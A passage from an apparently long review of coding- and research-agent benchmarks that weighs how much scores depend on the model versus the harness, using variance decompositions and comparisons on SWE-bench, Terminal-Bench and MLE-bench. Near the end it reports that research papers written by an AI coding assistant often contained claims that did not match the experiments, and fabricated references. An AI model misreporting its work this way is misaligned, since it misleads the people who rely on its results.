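Their minimal harness adds every step to the conversation, passes on raw error messages and doesn't retry a failed tool call. The improved harness summarises older steps, brings back earlier ones that look relevant, retries failed calls and offers fewer tools with shorter descriptions. The full harness does all this and also makes the model check its work at each step, watches for repeated actions and can return the agent to an earlier checkpoint. The table gives the percentage of tasks solved, averaged over the two runs.

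| | Minimal | Improved | Full | Model average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.1 | 52.5 | 56.5 | 65.5 | 58.2 |
| GPT-5.4 | 55.0 | 58.5 | 63.5 | 59.0 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 52.0 | 59.0 | 60.5 | 57.2 |
| Harness average | 53.2 | 58.0 | 63.2 | 58.1 |

The share of each part can be worked out by hand from squared distances. The harness averages lie 4.944 below, 0.111 below and 5.056 above the overall average of 58.1, and each applies to three cells, so the harness's sum of squares is

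$$SS_H = 3\,(4.944^2 + 0.111^2 + 5.056^2) \approx 150.1.$$

The same calculation for the models gives

$$SS_M = 3\,(0.056^2 + 0.889^2 + 0.944^2) \approx 5.1.$$

The squared distances of all nine scores from the overall average add up to 171.4. Subtracting the sums for the harness and the model leaves about 16.3 for the interaction between them. The harness therefore accounts for 88% of the variation in the scores, the model for 3% and the interaction for 9%.

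Zhang and colleagues report a different statistic, a ratio of 7.8. The numerator is the variance across harnesses for each model, averaged over models, and the denominator is the variance across models for each harness, averaged over harnesses. *MedicalHarness* includes a proof that the interaction between model and harness contributes to both averages. Here the interaction makes up about three quarters of the denominator, so the ratio understates the gap between the two main effects. The variance due to the harness alone is about 30 times the variance due to the model alone.

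The models' ranking also changes between harnesses. Three pairs of models and three pairs of harnesses give nine comparisons, and the two models in a pair swap places in six of them.

### Why the harness came out so far ahead

Zhang and colleagues chose the three models because their scores on a public coding leaderboard were almost identical (45.4, 45.3 and 44.6), so the models had little chance to differ. That choice fits their claim, which covers only models of similar ability, but it made the share attributed to the model almost certain to be small.

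If Kimi K2.6 had scored 20 points lower in every harness, the harness's share of the variation would have fallen from 88% to 14%, and the model's would have risen from 3% to 85%. Switching harnesses would still have changed each model's score by the same number of points.

Zhang and colleagues also designed the harnesses to differ in ways they expected to matter, and the limits they set probably magnified the effect. In their logs, agents in the minimal harness often reached a plausible fix and then ran out of steps. A harness that wastes fewer steps has a larger advantage when agents get only 50. In *What Does a Harness Buy?*, Liu and Han (2026) ran the small Qwen3.6-35B-A3B in mini-SWE-agent with looser limits. They tested it on almost all of SWE-bench Verified, and it solved about 67% of those tasks. That roughly matches the best combination in the grid, although mini-SWE-agent has none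 of the full harness's extra features.

The differences between models are also small compared with the error from using only 100 tasks. If two models disagree on 20% of tasks, the standard error of the difference between their scores is about

$$\sqrt{0.20/100} \approx 4.5 \text{ points}$$

with one run each, and a second run on the same tasks reduces it only somewhat. The gap between the best and worst model is 3.0 points in the minimal harness, 2.5 in the improved one and 5.0 in the full one, so chance could explain all three.

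The evidence for the reversals is even weaker. Three of the six depend on a gap of half a point, which is one extra success in 200 attempts. In the first run alone, those three comparisons were ties, leaving only three reversals.

The harness effect is much better supported. In both runs, all three models scored higher in the improved harness than in the minimal one, and higher still in the full one. The grid is good evidence that a harness can add about ten points on such tasks under tight limits, but it doesn't show much about how much harnesses matter relative to models in general.

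### Leaderboards with a wider range of models

Bulut came to nearly the opposite conclusion from public leaderboard data, using 166 runs on SWE-bench Verified and 143 on Terminal-Bench 2.0. To the model and harness abilities in Ge and colleagues' formula, $\theta_m$ and $\theta_h$, the analysis adds a term $\delta_a$ for whatever is particular to run $a$.Bulut assumes that the values of $\theta_m$ follow a normal distribution with variance $\sigma_m^2$, and makes the same assumption for the harness and pair terms. The software then looks for the variances that best explain which tasks each run solved. The model's share is

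$$\frac{\sigma_m^2}{\sigma_m^2+\sigma_h^2+\sigma_\delta^2}.$$

These variances are in log-odds, where a rise from 90% to 95% is about as large as one from 50% to 68%.

On all 166 SWE-bench runs, the model's share is 53%, the harness's 38% and the pair's 9%. Bulut warns against trusting this split because 93 of the 111 models appear in only one harness, and 39 of the 65 harnesses appear with only one model. If a company submits its own model in its own harness, neither appears anywhere else, and the agent does far better than average, the model's effect can't be separated from the harness's. The formula would still divide the extra ability in proportion to the estimated variances, assigning 53% to the model and 38% to the harness regardless of how much each actually contributed.

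Bulut therefore repeatedly removed runs whose model appeared in only one harness or whose harness had only one model, until no such runs remained. This left 35 runs, with ten models and ten harnesses, in which the model accounts for 81% of the variation, the harness for 14% and the particular combination of the two for 5%. Terminal-Bench has much more overlap, since 29 of its 55 models appear in more than one harness, and most of its runs included five attempts at each task. On Terminal-Bench, the model accounts for 88%, the harness for 8% and the combination for 4%.

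The SWE-bench estimate is very uncertain. Its intervals are 54% to 93% for the model, 2% to 39% for the harness and 2% to 14% for the pair. The Terminal-Bench intervals are much narrower, at 82% to 93% for the model, 4% to 14% for the harness and 2% to 6% for the pair.

The model's large share partly reflects how much models have improved. The SWE-bench runs date from October 2023 to September 2026, with success rates from 0.4% to 79.2%. Success rates vary far less among this month's leading models.

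A share of variance can also make the harness sound less important than it is. Among the 35 SWE-bench runs, the standard deviation is 2.26 log-odds for models and 0.92 for harnesses. If an agent has a 50% chance of solving a task, switching to a harness one standard deviation better would raise that chance to 72%. On Terminal-Bench, an improvement of one standard deviation would raise it to 62%. The gain over a whole benchmark would be smaller, because many tasks are so easy or so hard that the harness makes little difference.

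The pair term can also pick up errors in the data. Bulut removed two runs whose published files contradicted their reported scores, including a Gemini 3 Pro run with a reported score of 69.6% whose file marked every task as unsolved. Including the two runs would have increased the pair variance more than fivefold. Most of the other runs had no reported score to check against. Because teams choose their own models and harnesses, the shares describe the leaderboard, not causal effects.

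Shi, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index*, avoided this self-selection by running the agents themselves. They tested eight models on 6,627 tasks from 54 benchmarks, putting each model in Terminus 2 and in its developer's own product. After adjusting for the difficulty of each benchmark, they found that the best and worst models differed by 0.451 on a scale from 0 to 1, and the best and worst harnesses by 0.087, a ratio of 5.2. The choice of models, from GPT-5-nano to Claude Opus 4.6, ensured a large gap between them. The harness gap is still nearly nine percentage points, which is larger than the gap between many leading models.

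### The best harness and the best model

*How good is your harness?* (ICML 2026) reports that choosing the best harness raises scores on Terminal-Bench 2.0 about as much as choosing the best model. That is hard to reconcile with Bulut's figure of 88% for the model on the same benchmark.

The two analyses measure different things, but this doesn't fully explain the conflict. On Bulut's estimates, models vary by 1.55 log-odds and harnesses by 0.47, so choosing the best model should help about three times as much as choosing the best harness. The results would agree if the ICML paper compared a narrower range of models, or measured the gain for someone who already used a strong one. When the model is already strong, the harness can easily matter more. The best and worst of Gorinova and colleagues' nine entries with Claude Opus 4.6 were 21.8 points apart, and few models could have improved on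 Opus 4.6 by that much.

Even larger harness effects have appeared on HAL. Zhang and colleagues cite its results on SWE-bench Verified Mini, a set of 50 tasks. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 68% in SWE-agent and 34% in HAL's Generalist harness, GPT-5 scored 46% and 12%, and o4-mini's two scores were nearly 48 points apart.

Claude and GPT-5 both lost exactly 34 points when the harness changed. The harness effect was very large, but it was the same for these two models. Claude therefore led by 22 points in either harness, as long as both models used the same one.

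Hardy and colleagues used HAL's data to estimate how stable rankings are when the harness changes. Their "inter-scaffold reliability" measures how closely two harnesses would agree about the same models on the same tasks, with 1 for perfect agreement. It was 0.15 (interval 0.004 to 0.577) on Online-Mind2Web, a test of web browsing, and 0.85 (0.631 to 0.947) on CORE-Bench Hard, so both estimates are rough. Like the SWE-bench leaderboard, HAL has too few models tested with more than one harness. Its SWE-bench Verified Mini results cover 24 models but only 26 combinations of model and harness.

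Across all nine HAL benchmarks, Hardy and colleagues could not tell whether models or harnesses varied more. But they found an 84% probability that harnesses differ more than models in which tasks they suit. If so, a new harness could substantially change which tasks are solved while leaving the total score about the same.

### Harnesses people already use

Score differences between mature harnesses are often smaller. METR measures a model's time horizon, which is how long humans take on tasks that the model completes about half the time. One of its researchers compared two popular coding assistants with METR's default harnesses, running Claude Opus 4.5 in Claude Code and in a plain ReAct loop, and GPT-5 in Codex and in Triframe. Triframe has the model propose several actions and rate them before carrying one out.

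The researcher then resampled the results many times to see how often each harness scored higher. Claude Code beat ReAct in 50.7% of the samples, so neither was clearly better. Codex beat Triframe in only 14.5%, so Triframe was probably better, although the difference was not statistically significant. Giving Claude Code four times as many tokens barely changed its result.

This does not show that the harnesses are equal, because time horizons are too imprecise to reveal a small difference. The assistants may also have been at a disadvantage in unattended runs. For example, GPT-5 in Codex sometimes ended a run by offering to do further work, although there was no user to reply. METR's preliminary results also suggested that Opus 4.5 did better in ReAct than in Triframe and that GPT-5 did better in Triframe, so METR's two default harnesses may suit different models.

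Liu and Han provide the most useful comparison, because they also measured how much scores vary when the same setup is run again. They ran seven models in Claude Code, mini-SWE-agent and OpenCode, and repeated many of the runs. On the 45 hardest tasks in SWE-bench Verified, repeating a run changed the outcome of a median of 13% of tasks. Switching harness also changed 13%, while switching model changed 26%.

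This seems to contradict Hardy and colleagues' finding about which tasks get solved. The disagreement may be partly because HAL compares a general harness with benchmark-specific ones, and these differ from each other more than three established coding assistants do. HAL also has few repeated runs, so its data can't cleanly separate a harness's effects on particular tasks from chance. Liu and Han's result is more convincing for anyone choosing between existing coding assistants.

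On most of the remaining tasks, they could usually rule out large differences between harnesses. They tested four models on 445 of these tasks and made twelve comparisons, each between two harnesses. In eight of them, the 90% interval for the difference lay within five points of zero. Averaged over the four models, Claude Code and mini-SWE-agent were within two points of each other. Small task sets cannot support such conclusions. With 45 tasks, Liu and Han would detect a true difference of 13 points only about half the time.

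They also found large effects in particular pairings of model and harness. With Qwen3.8-27B, OpenCode scored eight to nine points below the other two harnesses. The main suspected cause is a limit on reply length. When a reply reached its limit, Claude Code asked the model to continue. OpenCode did not, and 34 of its attempts ended that way, 33 of them unsuccessfully. With DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, OpenCode instead led mini-SWE-agent by 14 points on the hard tasks, so no general ranking of the three harnesses could have predicted both results.

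A time limit can create a similar effect. Buchanan, Linderman and Ré (2026) found in *Benchmarks as Software* that moving an OpenAI model from Codex to Terminus 2 lowered its accuracy on Terminal-Bench 2.1 by up to 29.9 points. A larger budget per task closed the gap, so they concluded that the models in Terminus 2 were running out of time. CAIS stopped every run after 100 minutes, which may partly explain why it also found OpenAI's models weaker in Terminus 2 than in Codex.

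### When the pairing matters most

The share due to the pairing of model and harness can also be much larger than in Bulut's data. *When Agents Fail* (2026) reports tests of four models in four harnesses on Terminal-Bench 2, with four runs of each combination. These are the average scores for three of the models.

| | DeepAgents | OpenCode | Pi | Codex |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 26.4% | 26.1% | 28.7% | 28.7% |
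| DeepSeek | 45.8% | 40.4% | 44.7% | 37.6% |
| MiniMax-M3 | 21.6% | 39.6% | 33.1% | 34.6% |

DeepAgents was the best harness for DeepSeek and the worst for MiniMax. By the same sums of squares as before, the model accounts for 67% of the variation, the harness for 5% and the interaction between them for 28%. The harnesses' average scores over the three models are nearly equal, but MiniMax scores 18 points higher with OpenCode than with DeepAgents.

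Much of this gain is in consistency. MiniMax solved 46.1% of the tasks at least once in four runs in DeepAgents and 55.1% in OpenCode, so counting a task as solved if any of the four runs succeeds halves the 18-point gap. Some of the interaction is also due to chance, since the benchmark has only 89 tasks.

The best pairing can also depend on the task. *Finding the Right Fit* (2026), a comparison of 66 combinations on three benchmarks, reports that the best harness for Claude, GPT, GLM and DeepSeek changed with the benchmark, while Kimi did best in the openJiuwen harness on all three. Claude did best in Claude Code on two benchmarks and in OpenHands on Terminal-Bench, and GPT did not get its highest score in Codex on any of the three.

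The table compares the results that divide the variation into three parts. Bulut's shares are in log-odds and the others are in percentage points, so small differences between rows mean little.

| Source and benchmark | What it compares | Model | Harness | Pairing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues, SWE-bench Verified | Three similar models, three harnesses built to differ | 3% | 88% | 9% |
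| *When Agents Fail*, Terminal-Bench 2 | Three models, four existing harnesses | 67% | 5% | 28% |
| Bulut, SWE-bench Verified | Ten models, ten harnesses, 2023 to 2026 | 81% | 14% | 5% |
| Bulut, Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 55 models, 45 harnesses | 88% | 8% | 4% |

There is no general figure for the harness's share of agent performance, because the share depends on which models and harnesses are compared. Adding a weak model raises the model's share, and adding a badly designed harness raises the harness's share. It is more useful to report the difference in points between two named harnesses running the same named model, along with the results of a repeated run, than any of the percentages in these rows.

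### Cost and time

The harness can also change how much an agent spends to reach the same score. In *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents*, Vats and Golev (2026) ran two models in three harnesses on 50 tasks from Terminal-Bench Pro. Qwen 3.6 Plus solved 48% of the tasks in Goose and 50% in both OpenCode and OpenHands. MiniMax M2.5 solved 38% in Goose and 46% in the other two. Each model's scores differed by at most eight points across harnesses, and even the interval for the largest difference runs from zero to 18 points.

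With Qwen, Goose used about 28,000 tokens per solved task, OpenHands 841,000 and OpenCode 1,148,000. Vats and Golev conclude that token use can vary by a factor of 40 with the choice of harness, but by at most a factor of 1.3 with the choice of model.

The factor of 40 is probably too high. Goose's figure works out to about 750 tokens per turn. A harness normally sends its instructions and the conversation so far with every call, and even mini-SWE-agent's instructions and tool definitions take 800 tokens, by Liu and Han's count, so Goose's counter probably leaves out most of the repeated text. Vats and Golev acknowledge that the harnesses count tokens differently, but consider the ratio robust because Goose reports a total. OpenCode and OpenHands report tokens the same way, and the gap between them is only 1.4 times with Qwen and 1.8 times with MiniMax.

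Cost doesn't rise in proportion to tokens, because providers charge less for text they have recently processed. Liu and Han calculated the cost of each run from its tokens at list prices. For GLM-5.3-Flash, the most expensive harness cost three to four times as much as the cheapest. For Claude Opus 5.5, the difference was only 8%. Claude Code sends 16,600 tokens of instructions and tool definitions with each call, but it was not always the most expensive. With DeepSeek-V4-Flash, mini-SWE-agent used the most tokens because the model took 141 steps in it, compared with 104 in Claude Code, and the harness resent the growing conversation at each step.

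Even in the experiment that gave the harness 88% of the credit for success, the model had the largest effect on running time. Zhang and colleagues' tests, run one after another, took 8 hours with GPT-5.4, 25 with GLM-5.1 and 51 with Kimi K2.6. When the running times are divided up in the same way as the scores, the model accounts for 84%, the harness for 9% and the interaction for 7%. These times partly reflect the speed of each company's servers, which would also affect how long a user waits.

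### How little of this is machine learning work

Almost all of these tasks come from ordinary software and terminal work. SWE-bench includes bugs in scikit-learn, a machine learning library, but the agents fix the library's code rather than use it to build a predictive model. The analyses here don't report separate results for the model-training tasks in Terminal-Bench or in METR's tests.

Vats and Golev do report them. Eight of their 50 tasks were machine learning tasks, and each harness ran them with two models, for 16 attempts per harness. Goose and OpenCode each succeeded in 9, and OpenHands in 7. A gap of two successes is far too small to show a difference between the harnesses.

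Liu and Han's closest test to a machine learning benchmark uses 150 data analysis problems from a benchmark called DABstep. They ran DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash on these problems twice in each harness. Claude Code had the highest score in the first run and the lowest in the second, and the scores ranged only from 71.3% to 76.0%. On HAL, the closest tasks are the research reproductions in CORE-Bench Hard, the benchmark on which model rankings were most similar across harnesses.

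This evidence suggests that general assistants may perform similarly on short analysis tasks, but it is weak evidence of how they would compare on MLE-bench. Vats and Golev stopped each attempt after 15 minutes, while an agent on MLE-bench has 24 hours and may spend most of them training models. If a harness can lower a model's score by 30 points when it uses up a terminal task's time limit, its use of time could matter at least as much when each idea takes an hour to test.

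## Whether purpose-built research agents outperform general coding assistants

In the first MLE-bench results, from October 2024, AIDE, the purpose-built research agent, clearly outperformed OpenHands and MLAB. Chan and colleagues ran GPT-4o in all three harnesses, with 24 hours per competition on the same kind of machine and no test scores during the run. The leaderboard gives medal rates across 75 competitions of 8.6% for AIDE (six or seven medals), 4.9% for OpenHands (fewer than four) and 1.6% for MLAB (about one).

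Much of AIDE's lead probably came from running longer, since OpenHands runs often ended early. A model that plans its own experiments and keeps working needs AIDE's fixed loop less, so the 2024 result may not hold for newer models.

### One long session against a search

Brilliantov and colleagues ran the most careful test of whether purpose-built research agents outperform general coding assistants. They kept the model, hardware and time the same, showed no agent a test score, and added the usual parts of a research harness one at a time. Most of their runs used GLM 5.2 on 29 MLE-bench competitions, only five of which are in MLE-bench Lite.

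Brilliantov and colleagues began by comparing a chat interface with OpenCode, a coding assistant. In the chat version, the model received a description of the task and data and replied with a complete script. The harness ran the script and sent back any errors. In OpenCode, the model could inspect the data, run code and fix errors itself. Each version had up to six hours to produce one submission. Moving to OpenCode helped GLM 5.2 and Kimi K3 more than any later change did. It made almost no difference to the preview releases of DeepSeek V4 but clearly helped the final releases, which had more training as coding agents. They suspect that models now learn from this training some of what harnesses used to provide. That is plausible, but the evidence comes from a single family of models.

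They then chained these sessions into a 24-hour search and compared four rules for choosing what the next session should build on. Chain takes the latest solution, and Greedy takes the one with the best validation score. Best-of-N starts every session from scratch. UCB1 balances good scores against neglected solutions by choosing the solution $n$ with the highest value of

$$R(n) = \frac{r_n}{N-1} + 0.75\sqrt{\frac{\ln(N+1)}{c_n+1}}.$$

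Here $N$ is the number of solutions so far, and $c_n$ is the number of times the harness has revised solution $n$. The rank $r_n$ depends on the best validation score that $n$ or any of its descendants has reached, and the worst solution has rank 0.

Malena, the thin loop around OpenCode, has no search rule, so the model decides what to try throughout one 24-hour session. Percentiles in the table are the share of human leaderboard entries that the agent beat.

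| Method | Percentile of the submission it chose | Percentile of its best submission | Malena's lead in medal rate, in points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malena | 69.3 | 71.2 | – |
| UCB1 | 66.9 | 70.9 | 6.6 (0.4 to 12.9) |
| Greedy | 66.2 | 69.0 | 6.6 (0.5 to 12.8) |
| Chain | 64.7 | 66.9 | 7.7 (1.1 to 14.8) |
| Best-of-N | 64.2 | 71.0 | 11.9 (5.6 to 18.6) |

The intervals come from paired comparisons. If $\bar a_t$ and $\bar b_t$ are the average results of two methods on competition $t$, the difference between the methods over $T$ competitions is

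$$\Delta = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}(\bar a_t - \bar b_t).$$

Both methods are tested on the same competitions, so differences in difficulty cancel out. Brilliantov and colleagues resampled the runs of each competition to see how much $\Delta$ would vary by chance.

No search rule was significantly better than another. The largest gap in percentile was 2.7 points, between UCB1 and Best-of-N, with an interval from −1.4 to 6.6. The difference in medal rate between UCB1 and Greedy was zero, with an interval of ±5.7 points. The choice of rule therefore seems to matter little, although these comparisons could have missed a difference of five points. There may also have been few solutions to choose from. A session could last six hours, so some 24-hour searches may have produced only a handful of solutions, while AIDE's tree can hold hundreds.

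Malena won medals in 59.4% of the competitions, significantly more than any of the searches. However, its lead over UCB1 comes from a few competitions, as it did better on seven, worse on three and the same on 19. The intervals account for random variation between runs but not for the choice of competitions, so the lead might disappear on a different set.

The table also suggests that Malena's advantage came from choosing better among its submissions. Best-of-N's best submissions were about as good as Malena's, but it often failed to choose them, which lost it 6.8 percentile points, compared with 1.9 for Malena. Brilliantov and colleagues think this is because each new Best-of-N session sets aside its own validation data, so the harness compares scores from different tests, while Malena can keep one validation split throughout. In 12-hour runs, they gave the separate sessions a common starting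 point and validation method. This reduced the loss from 5.4 points to 2.0, but the best submissions also got worse, so the final result did not improve.

A long session also lets the model reuse its work. In a competition to identify individual whales from photographs of their tails, GLM 5.2 saved 80 versions of its code and settled on a two-stage method within the first 17. The first stage turned each photograph into a list of numbers, and the second looked for the most similar known whales. The model spent the other 63 versions improving parts of this method, for example by trying different image models or a higher resolution. In effect, it chose this search strategy itself, since no rule in the harness enforced it.

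### Which additions helped

The most useful addition was a tool that reports the remaining time and the state of the hardware. Without the tools for running jobs in the background, Malena's medal rate was 62.1% with this tool and 50.6% without it. Automatic messages about the time lowered the rate from 59.4% to 48.9%. The model apparently benefits from being able to check the time when it needs to, but not from being interrupted with it.

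Running several agents did not help either. On 14 harder competitions, Malena alone won medals in 55.7%. Three copies sharing one machine reached 52.4%, and letting them message each other reduced this to 33.3%. Encouraging Malena to delegate to sub-agents gave 45.2%, although that drop was not statistically significant.

The shorter OpenCode sessions gained more from added tools and advice. A search tool for pretrained models raised their average percentile by 1.9 points, which was barely significant. Six additions together, including that tool, stricter advice on validation and information about the time, raised the medal rate from 36.8% to 41.8%. Advice in the harness may therefore help more when an agent has only one serious attempt than when it has a day to learn from its mistakes.

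Brilliantov and colleagues conclude that elaborate harnesses add little when the model is strong. Their tests support this for additions that clearly hurt results, such as messages between agents, but are too weak to rule out a useful gain from others. For example, in 12-hour runs on the 14 harder competitions, encouraging delegation raised the medal rate by 4 points, with an interval from −6 to 14.

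The clock tool also limits what Malena's results show about general assistants. An unmodified OpenCode lacks this tool, and the tool's effect was larger than the gap between Malena and UCB1.

### Four research agents with the same models

Brilliantov and colleagues then compared four published research agents with Malena. MLEvolve searches a tree of programs and prompts the model for one piece of code at a time. Arbor keeps a tree of ideas and sends each one to a separate worker. ScienceFlow runs exploratory workers in parallel. AiScientist is closer to a general assistant because the model chooses the next step within a single conversation, but its tools are specific to research and it keeps its notes in files.

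Every agent had 24 hours on the same hardware and saw no test scores. The set now had 30 competitions, four of which the researchers had repaired because their files leaked answers or lacked necessary data. These are the medal rates for the submissions the agents chose themselves.

| Model | Malena | Arbor | AiScientist | MLEvolve | ScienceFlow |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 60.0% | 60.0% | 52.2% | 50.0% | – |
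| GLM 5.2 | 62.5% | 45.8% | 47.1% | 39.2% | 24.4% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 44.4% | 50.0% | 45.6% | 26.7% | 34.4% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 17.8% | – | 20.0% | 22.2% | – |

With GLM 5.2, Malena beat all four by at least 15 points, all significantly. With Kimi K3, its only significant lead in medal rate was over MLEvolve. With DeepSeek V4 Flash, Arbor did better than Malena, but not significantly. With Gemma 4 31B, the smallest model, MLEvolve finished 10.5 percentile points ahead of Malena (interval 6.4 to 14.7).

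Brilliantov and colleagues see a trend in which only weaker models still need a hand-built workflow. The comparison between Gemma and the other models fits this trend, but comparisons among the stronger models fit it less well. Malena led Arbor by 16.7 points with GLM 5.2 and tied it with Kimi K3, although the two models did about equally well in Malena. The fit between model and harness seems to matter as much as the model's strength.

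The results also depend on how well the researchers set up other people's agents. With DeepSeek V4 Flash at its maximum reasoning setting, MLEvolve won no medals on a test set of ten competitions. The model's reasoning was so long that MLEvolve completed only about 18 programs per run. At the medium setting, it completed about 63 and won medals in 25% of the competitions. Brilliantov and colleagues found this problem and used the medium setting. They also fixed software faults in MLEvolve and ScienceFlow, and tested several other settings without finding a clear improvement.

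Even so, Brilliantov and colleagues may not have run every rival agent at its best. ScienceFlow and MLEvolve both have published medal rates above 60% on the full benchmark. Different models, competitions and hardware could explain much of the gap between those rates and the ones in this comparison. But the team had developed Malena on nearly the same competitions with GLM 5.2, the model with which it had its largest lead. The results better support the claim that a simple session can match good research agents than the claim that it beats them by 15 points.

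They found a similar pattern on 40 NatureBench tasks, with eight hours per task. With GLM 5.2, Malena clearly beat the published result on 21.7% of the tasks, AiScientist on 17.5% and MLEvolve on 10.8%. With Kimi K3, Malena did so on 26.7%, AiScientist on 27.1% and MLEvolve on 11.7%. All three agents could request their test score without limit, and only their best score counted. MLEvolve requested its score about half as often as the others, so counting only the best score may have put it at a disadvantage.

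With GLM 5.2 on MLE-bench, AiScientist's estimated model cost was $1.95 per run, compared with $12.12 for Malena, which resends its whole conversation to the model at every turn. The saving is a modest part of the total cost, because renting the GPU for 24 hours costs between $24 and $85.

### The same models in Claude Code or Codex

Malena is a modified assistant that its own developers tested. Du and colleagues compared their own harness with ordinary products by running nine models on MLE-bench Lite, both in that harness and in Claude Code or Codex. Du is also the first author of the MLEvolve paper, but the newer harness is much lighter than MLEvolve and has no search rule. It stores each attempt in a tree and gives the model tools to revisit old attempts, discard untrustworthy scores and call a sub-agent for analysis.

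Du and colleagues report gold, silver and bronze medals separately for their own harness, along with "Med+", the share of competitions in which the agent beat the median human. For the general assistants they report only the share of competitions with any medal, so the systems can be compared only on that measure. Each of Lite's 22 competitions accounts for about 4.5 percentage points.

| Model | Du and colleagues' harness | General assistant | Change, in competitions |
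|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 37.9% | 42.4% (Claude Code) | +1.0 |
| Ornith-1.5-35B-A3B | 39.4% | 47.0% (Claude Code) | +1.7 |
| Nex-N2.5-mini | 47.0% | 36.4% (Claude Code) | −2.3 |
| MLExpert | 72.7% | 69.7% (Claude Code) | −0.7 |
| MiniMax M3 | 68.2% | 54.5% (Codex) | −3.0 |
| GLM-5.3 | 72.7% | 77.3% (Claude Code) | +1.0 |
| Kimi K3 | 72.7% | 72.7% (Claude Code) | 0 |
| GPT-5.5 | 72.7% | 68.2% (Codex) | −1.0 |
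| GPT-5.6 Sol | 77.3% | 72.7% (Codex) | −1.0 |

The purpose-built harness did better with five models, the general assistant did better with three, and Kimi K3 scored the same with both. On average, the purpose-built harness was ahead by 2.2 points, or about half a competition, which is too little to show a general advantage.

The individual differences are uncertain too. The first four models in the table had three runs in each harness, and none of their differences is much more than 1.5 times its standard error. The other five had one run in each, so a change of one competition could easily be luck. MiniMax M3's loss of three competitions in Codex is the most notable, but Du and colleagues did not run it in Claude Code, so the cause could be specific to Codex rather than common to general assistants.

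Most of these comparisons used the same model and graders. In their own tests, Du and colleagues gave agents 12 hours per competition on one H200 GPU, and the agents had to judge their work by their own validation. They took the Claude Code score for Kimi K3 and the Codex score for GPT-5.6 Sol from another paper, so the time limits and hardware may differ in the comparisons for those two models.

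Training raised MLExpert's medal rate by 35 points in Du and colleagues' own harness and by 27 points in Claude Code. The trained model's scores in the two harnesses differed by only three points, so most of what it had learned carried over to a general assistant.

The table is weaker evidence about agents such as MLEvolve, because Du and colleagues' harness already leaves the main decisions to the model, much as Claude Code does, and similar designs should get similar results. Brilliantov and colleagues' comparison is better evidence about elaborate searches, even though their general assistant was a modified one.

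### Reproducing and producing research

On CORE-Bench Hard, which tests paper reproduction, Claude Opus 4.5 scored 42% in CORE-Agent, the benchmark's own agent, and 78% in Claude Code, a general coding assistant. The model and tasks were the same, but it is unclear whether the time and hardware were, or whether Nicholas Carlini had added anything to Claude Code. Small differences in conditions could hardly explain a 36-point gain, so a harness written for a benchmark can evidently lower a newer model's score.

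Tests of original research are harder to interpret. *ResearchGym* (Garikaparthi, Patwardhan and Cohan, 2026) uses five machine learning papers from 2025 conferences, with each paper's new method removed from its code. Agents had to invent a method that would beat the older ones. An agent's score is its result divided by the original paper's, so 1.0 means it matched the paper.

Their own agent, a plain ReAct loop with GPT-5, averaged 0.39 over three runs per task. Codex with GPT-5.2-Codex averaged 0.62, and Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.5 averaged 0.24. Claude Code's average is low mainly because it produced no valid result for the main measure on three tasks. On a continual learning task, it scored 0.985, slightly ahead of Codex.

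Garikaparthi and colleagues write that harness comparisons are meaningful only under identical settings, but each harness in their comparison ran a different model, so the scores cannot show which harness was best. Codex and Claude Code also had $20 and 24 hours by default, while the researchers' own agent had $10 and 12 hours. The extra time probably explains little of the difference in scores, because continuing that agent's best runs for another 12 hours did not improve them. All the agents could call the grading program during their runs, and the researchers used the same type of GPU throughout.

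Garikaparthi and colleagues also tried two purpose-built systems that search over trees of solutions, AI-Scientist-v2 and ML-Master. Both performed poorly, although ML-Master had led MLE-bench. This suggests that success on MLE-bench's Kaggle problems may not carry over to open-ended research. However, they had to adapt both systems to the new tasks, which may explain some of the poor performance.

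*How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compares whole papers written by general assistants with 102 papers from FARS, a closed system that the company Analemma built to automate research. Claude Code, Codex and Kimi Code each wrote 39 papers on 13 topics in computer science. They used the researchers' harness, ResearchArena, which gives an assistant a topic and short guidelines for developing an idea, running experiments and writing up the results.

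An automatic reviewer scored every paper from 0 to 10. Claude Code averaged 5.45, FARS 5.06, Codex 4.93 and Kimi Code 4.24. The difference between Claude Code and FARS is about three times its standard error, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. ResearchArena's papers cost an average of about $9 each across the three assistants, compared with a reported $1,040 for FARS.

The scores are a poor measure of research quality, however. When the same automatic reviewer was run on 200 papers submitted to a major machine learning conference, it scored the accepted papers only 0.25 points higher than the rejected ones, compared with a gap of 1.52 points from human reviewers. It was also given only the text. When agents reviewed the ResearchArena papers together with the code and logs, Claude Code's average fell by 0.85. A manual check found that 31% of its papers contained claims that did not match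 the experiments, and 36% had fabricated references.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues did not match the model, topics, hardware or budget between ResearchArena and FARS, and they checked the code and logs only for their own papers. The comparison therefore shows that a general assistant can produce equally convincing papers for about a hundredth of the cost, but not that the research is as good. The researchers themselves judged that none of the 117 papers was good enough for a leading conference.

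### Better research harnesses

Developers of research agents can reply that their designs are improving too. In *Demystifying the Autoresearch Harness*, Tam, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) changed one part of an agent's memory at a time, using three models on ten MLE-bench competitions and 50 problems from KernelBench, where the task is to write faster versions of GPU programs.

The most successful change, called folding, replaces each past attempt with a short summary and lets the model reopen the full record. The basic version kept only the latest attempts that fitted into the model's context, about six on average, while folding kept a record of 42. Folding gave the best result with every model on both benchmarks. On MLE-bench, the gain was 7.9% with gpt-oss-120b, the weakest of the three models, and 1.6% with GPT-6 Sol, the strongest. The smaller gain fits the idea that strong models need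 less help, but GPT-6 Sol also had less room to improve because it already scored 93 on a scale where 100 is the threshold for a gold medal. On KernelBench, folding improved GPT-6 Sol's result by 8.3%.

The researchers combined folding with a rule that deletes unused lessons from the agent's notes, and called the result MLEvolver. With GPT-6 Sol, it won medals in 16 of the 22 Lite competitions. The relative gains they report imply that AIDE won medals in 13 and OpenEvolve, an agent that evolves a population of programs, in 14. MLEvolver's advantage was clearer on 50 of KernelBench's hardest problems, where it made the programs three times as fast on average, compared with 1.85 times for AIDE and 1.41 for OpenEvolve.

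All three agents used the same model and had 100 attempts and a context of 32,000 tokens, but their running time and cost could still have differed. In the MLE-bench tests, the agents received a score after every attempt, and the medal rate counted the best submission, so these rates are not comparable with those from runs without such feedback.

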